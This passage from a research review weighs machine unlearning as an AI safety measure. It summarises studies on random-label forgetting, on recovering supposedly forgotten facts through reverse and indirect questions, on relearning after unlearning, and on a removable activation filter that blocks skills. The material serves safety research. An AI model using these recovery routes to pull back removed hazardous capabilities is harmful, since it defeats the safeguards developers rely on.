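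Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, analyze random-label unlearning. They study deleting data from image models, not removing skills from language models, and they randomize the labels of only the deleted examples. They include a small mathematical model in which two features can predict a label. The shortcut feature works on all the data, while the core feature predicts the label correctly on the data to be kept and has the opposite relation to it on the data to be deleted. In the full dataset the core feature's contributions cancel out, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the deleted data comes to rely on the core feature, and the ratio of shortcut strength to core strength tends to zero.

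Random labels lead to a different result. If e is the fraction of data deleted, then

shortcut strength / core strength → (1 − e) / (2e)

For e = 0.05 the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so the shortcut still dominates. The ratio follows from how the model becomes indifferent on the deleted examples. Random labels push its output on those examples toward zero, and because the two features point in opposite directions there, the model can reach zero by learning just enough of the core feature to cancel the shortcut. The shortcut remains, so random labels can make a model indifferent without removing what it had learned.

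Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier after deleting 20% of its training data. They measured how much of the retrained model's set of features was missing from each unlearned model, with 0 meaning nothing was missing. Random-label unlearning had the highest score, 0.160. They also froze each model's internal representation and trained a new output layer to recognize flowers. Accuracy was 75.5% after random-label unlearning, the lowest of the eight methods, compared with 90.3% for the retrained model and 89.7% for the original.

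For another method, SalUn, the researchers put the missing features back and recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers. Adding random features did not have the same effect, which suggests that the absence of those specific features caused much of the loss.

This large internal change does not necessarily contradict the finding that forgetting in language models is shallow, because the two studies measured different things. A probe for one task tests only whether the hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones, which they can do even if much else in them has changed. Random labels may therefore leave the targeted skill in place but damage features that other tasks need. Probing the language models for tasks other than the one they were trained to forget would test this.

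## What this means for unlearning as a safety measure, and how later work compares

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing a chosen skill from a model by fine-tuning is difficult and unpredictable. The skills they mention are fairly mild ones, generating hate speech and answering questions unrelated to a product's purpose. They do not discuss weapons or cyberattacks.

The study's tasks represent even hate speech only loosely. The closest, ToxiGen, only tests whether the model can judge if a statement is toxic. A developer who wants a model to stop writing hate speech probably still wants it to recognize hate speech, if only so that it can decline to write it. The ToxiGen result therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to remove the ability to produce such text.

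### What a safety use would need

To protect against misuse, unlearning would have to work on questions phrased in ways the developer did not foresee, leave the model's other abilities intact, remove the underlying information, and survive later changes to the model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list and adds low cost and resistance to deliberate attacks.

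The forgetting study partly tests whether forgetting carries over to new phrasings. The held-out questions were new, but they came from the same dataset as the training questions and used the same prompt format. A forget accuracy of 0.50 on RTE therefore shows that forgetting extended to new pairs of sentences, but not that it would extend to the same judgment asked for in another way. This limitation matters less where forgetting failed, because keeping the same format makes the test easier. On ARC Easy, the model still got 86% of questions right in the format used for forgetting.

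The study also measured damage to other abilities, through cross-task forgetting, but its method did nothing to prevent that damage. Many unlearning methods minimize a sum of two losses, which Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write in essence as

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss is low when the model still does well on examples it should keep, and α sets its weight. Random-label forgetting, as Zhang and colleagues used it, has only the forget loss. A developer would normally add a retain loss, which might change how far forgetting spreads and how much damage it does. Training a model to keep answering science questions while it forgets entailment could teach it to distinguish the two tasks, or could just confine the forgetting to the training questions.

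As for removing the information, the linear probes pointed to suppression, with the reservations already described. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact definition of removal for facts. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained model's parameters and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

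where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different.

The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge, which makes it hard to extend to skills. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on the two sentences and on a general command of language, so the answer is not an arbitrary fact that a model either stores or lacks. Removing everything that helps a model find the answer would remove much of its ability to read.

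Zhang and colleagues did not test whether forgetting lasts. They retrained the models on correct answers, but only to compare the order of forgetting with the order of relearning, and they had no control model that had never learned the skill. For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found that models could regain at least 88% of their earlier accuracy after unlearning by any of three methods, including one that trains on wrong answers.

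### From two-answer tests to dangerous capabilities

These results are far from showing how unlearning would affect dangerous capabilities in current models. The study measured which of two given answers a model assigned a higher probability, but helping with a cyberattack requires the model to produce a working sequence of actions. A model could stop favoring the correct answer and still write a correct solution to an open question. It could also assign a higher probability to a correct answer that it would never have produced.

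Partial forgetting may give more protection than accuracy on single questions would indicate. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and unlearning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 80%. On a short test, most of the skill would seem to have survived, but the chance of completing all ten steps without an error would fall from about 60% to about 11%. The protection would be weaker if the user or the model could check each step and try again.

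Because Zhang and colleagues used a low learning rate and small training sets, and did not compare random labels with methods built for unlearning, their results are weak evidence about how well the best available method would do. They are still good evidence that forgetting on the training questions need not spread beyond them.

The study's three models date from 2019, 2021 and 2023, and none had the further training that often teaches today's assistants to refuse dangerous requests. Other researchers have tested unlearning on newer models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used different methods, so their results do not show whether ARC Easy would also resist unlearning with random labels in those models.

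### Harder questions and better training data

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, studied facts rather than skills, and tested the kind of rephrasing that Zhang and colleagues left out. They collected 25 facts per topic and asked about them in three ways. For the Challenger disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks about "the disaster of January 1986", so the model must work out which disaster is meant. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them revealed it.

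The researchers compared two sets of training data. The narrow set copied the design of an older dataset, with direct questions about the target facts and questions on related topics that the model should still be able to answer. The fuller set added reverse questions and a wider range of questions the model should still answer, such as one about the Challenger Deep, which shares only a word with the forgotten topic. Indirect questions appeared only in the tests.

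They trained Llama-3.2-3B with several methods. RMU pushes the model's hidden states in a random direction on text about the target topic. NPO lowers the probability of the original answers. JensUn trains the model to refuse target questions and keep its original output on everything else. JensUn++ is the researchers' improved version of JensUn. The table gives the percentage of the 25 Challenger facts that the tests could still recover.

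| Method | Narrow data, direct questions | Narrow data, direct and indirect | Narrow data, all questions | Fuller data, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 | 12 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each of the 25 facts is worth four percentage points. Direct questions recovered one fact from the RMU model, and adding indirect questions raised the number to 20. A developer who asked only direct questions would have thought RMU had almost succeeded.

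The fuller data cut the number of facts recoverable from the NPO model from 24 to 3 but did not help RMU. NPO still lowered accuracy on questions the model should be able to answer after unlearning, from 51.1% to 39.8%, while JensUn++ lowered it only to 50.5%.

The 0% for JensUn++ calls for some caution because the researchers tuned the methods' settings on this topic and model, and the older JensUn also reached 0% with the fuller data. The two methods differed more clearly in a harder test, where the model had to forget four topics one after another. The share of recoverable facts fell from 95% to 14% with JensUn and to 3% with JensUn++. The model also answered 77% of the target questions with gibberish after JensUn, but none after JensUn++. The first three topics stayed at 0% after the model unlearned the fourth, which is some evidence that the forgetting lasts through further training.

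In the same four-topic test, JensUn++ still lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 38.7% on other facts about the same people and things, such as the Challenger shuttle's earlier flights.

These results weaken a pessimistic reading of the forgetting study, since they show that forgetting can fail to spread because of the training examples rather than a general limit on fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of examples from 100 to 1,000, but not how diverse they were. A comparable test for skills would randomize the answers to entailment questions from several datasets and formats, train the model to keep its answers on closely related tasks, and then test it on a new dataset and format.

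Even so, the remedy may work less well for skills. Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as asymmetric because the facts to forget form a finite list, while the knowledge to retain is everything else. With a skill, what to forget and what to retain are both open-ended, so there is no list of 25 entailments from which to write reverse and indirect questions.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, found the same weakness when they tested 15 unlearning methods on three datasets. The models could still recall paraphrased answers, and they retained the target facts in their intermediate layers, much as the probes showed for skills. An earlier version of the paper illustrates how far forgetting should spread with the example of a model that has unlearned who Prince Charles's son is. That model should also fail when asked for the son's birthday or for Prince William's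 father. Wang and colleagues' own method trains the model toward the answers it gives when noise obscures the subject of the question. It improved forgetting of both the target facts and related ones.

### Why common knowledge may be harder to unlearn

Krishnan and colleagues found that how often a fact appears in the training data helps predict forgetting, a factor Zhang and colleagues did not examine. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others, and then used questions and answers to make the models unlearn details such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, scores on the target questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. But when the model had to continue a biography from its opening, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent ones.

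The gap between answering questions and completing biographies widened with model size, so more of what the larger models retained stayed hidden. The largest had only 210 million parameters, which makes this trend weak evidence about current models. The effect of frequency also appeared in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. The researchers compared facts such as well-known and obscure capital cities, whose typical frequencies differed by at least a factor of 100.

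The frequency of facts in pretraining text might explain why results on the two ARC sets differed. If the easier school science questions concern more common facts, the model would have been trained on them more and retained them better. Zhang and colleagues did not measure frequency, and Meta has not published Llama-2's training data, but anyone could repeat their experiment on OLMo, whose training data is public, and count how often the facts appear.

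Specialist details about a dangerous process are probably rare in training text and so easier to unlearn than school science. But the general chemistry and biology needed to use those details are common, and a developer would want to keep most of that knowledge anyway.

Krishnan and colleagues also give a reason for caution about methods that teach refusal. When they trained models to answer "I don't know", the models stopped answering the questions but still completed the biographies with at least 98% accuracy. JensUn++ partly addresses this problem. A third of each question's test variants were fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the training taught the model to refuse even after it had begun the answer. However, the tests still measure only output, and a model that refuses thoroughly can retain the information.

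Neither Krishnan and colleagues nor *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* cites the forgetting study. Their findings are therefore independent evidence on similar questions, not replications or responses.

### Blocking a skill instead of removing it

In that last paper, Li, Sun and Weng report much greater success at unlearning skills than Zhang and colleagues had. Their best method, Key Space Detection, cut performance on the target skill by over 80% in most tests and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. They used it on math, Python coding and reading comprehension in seven languages. For math and coding they tested four models, including Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-7B, the main model in the forgetting study.

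The method involves no training. The researchers run the model on examples of the skill and record the activations inside its feed-forward layers, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. For each neuron i they compute the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, which together define a box around the recorded values:

μᵢ − ασᵢ < uᵢ < μᵢ + ασᵢ for every neuron i

Here u is the set of activations for a new query and α sets the size of the box. If a query falls inside the box, the system stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained all the math queries and none of the coding ones.

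This meets a broad behavioral definition of unlearning, since the user no longer sees the skill. But the parameters have not changed, and removing the detector would restore the full skill. The method is more like a filter on the model's internal activity than a change to what the model has learned. That may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot switch the filter off, but it offers no protection once the company has released the weights.

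It is also unclear from the tests how far the detector generalizes. The math and coding test questions came from the same collections as the examples that defined the box, and each collection has its own style. The box may partly detect that style, so a math problem written as a legal dispute or a recipe could fall outside it. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that their approach can remove only capabilities that a dataset captures, and that the queries for a skill may not fill a simple box. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so typical performance may be lower.

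In the forgetting study, Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting spread further on tasks whose questions had similar hidden states, and a detector of this kind also needs that similarity. Broad skills may therefore be difficult for both approaches. Coding and school math are fairly distinct, but the ability to assist with a cyberattack overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and system administration.

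### Limits that better methods would not remove

Such overlap is central to the argument of Barez and colleagues, who consider unlearning more promising for deleting particular data, as in privacy requests, than for controlling capabilities. A capability often comes from combining pieces of knowledge that are harmless separately, so a model could forget every document on a dangerous subject and still infer some of the content from what remains. Removing more knowledge would damage legitimate uses and could weaken other protections, because a model that has lost its knowledge of security flaws may leave them in the code it writes.

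Barez and colleagues make a mostly conceptual case and do not measure how often models rebuild lost capabilities. The forgetting study supplies a small piece of the missing evidence. Training a model on random answers to one task also damaged its performance on others, and the subject of the training questions did not predict that damage. But the damage was accidental, and the study does not show a model rebuilding anything. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be one part of a wider safety framework, and that controlling capabilities also requires other approaches.

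In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (NeurIPS 2025), Cooper, Bogen and colleagues are doubtful about unlearning even in the ideal case, where a model is retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. A model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman may still be able to draw something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalize beyond their training data. By the same reasoning, perfectly removing a set of hazardous documents would not guarantee that a model could never give hazardous advice.

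Cooper and colleagues are also skeptical of suppression, because it acts on outputs and cannot control what people do with them. The same answer may help one person repair a system and another attack it. They accept that unlearning can have limited benefits, but doubt it will ever achieve full legal compliance.

Many current AI products combine a model with web search, stored memories and other tools. Xu and colleagues point out that information removed from the model's parameters can survive in these other places or come back through them. A model that has truly forgotten a hazardous fact could still read it on a web page and use it. No test of the model alone would reveal this, whether it uses two answers or thousands of rephrased questions.
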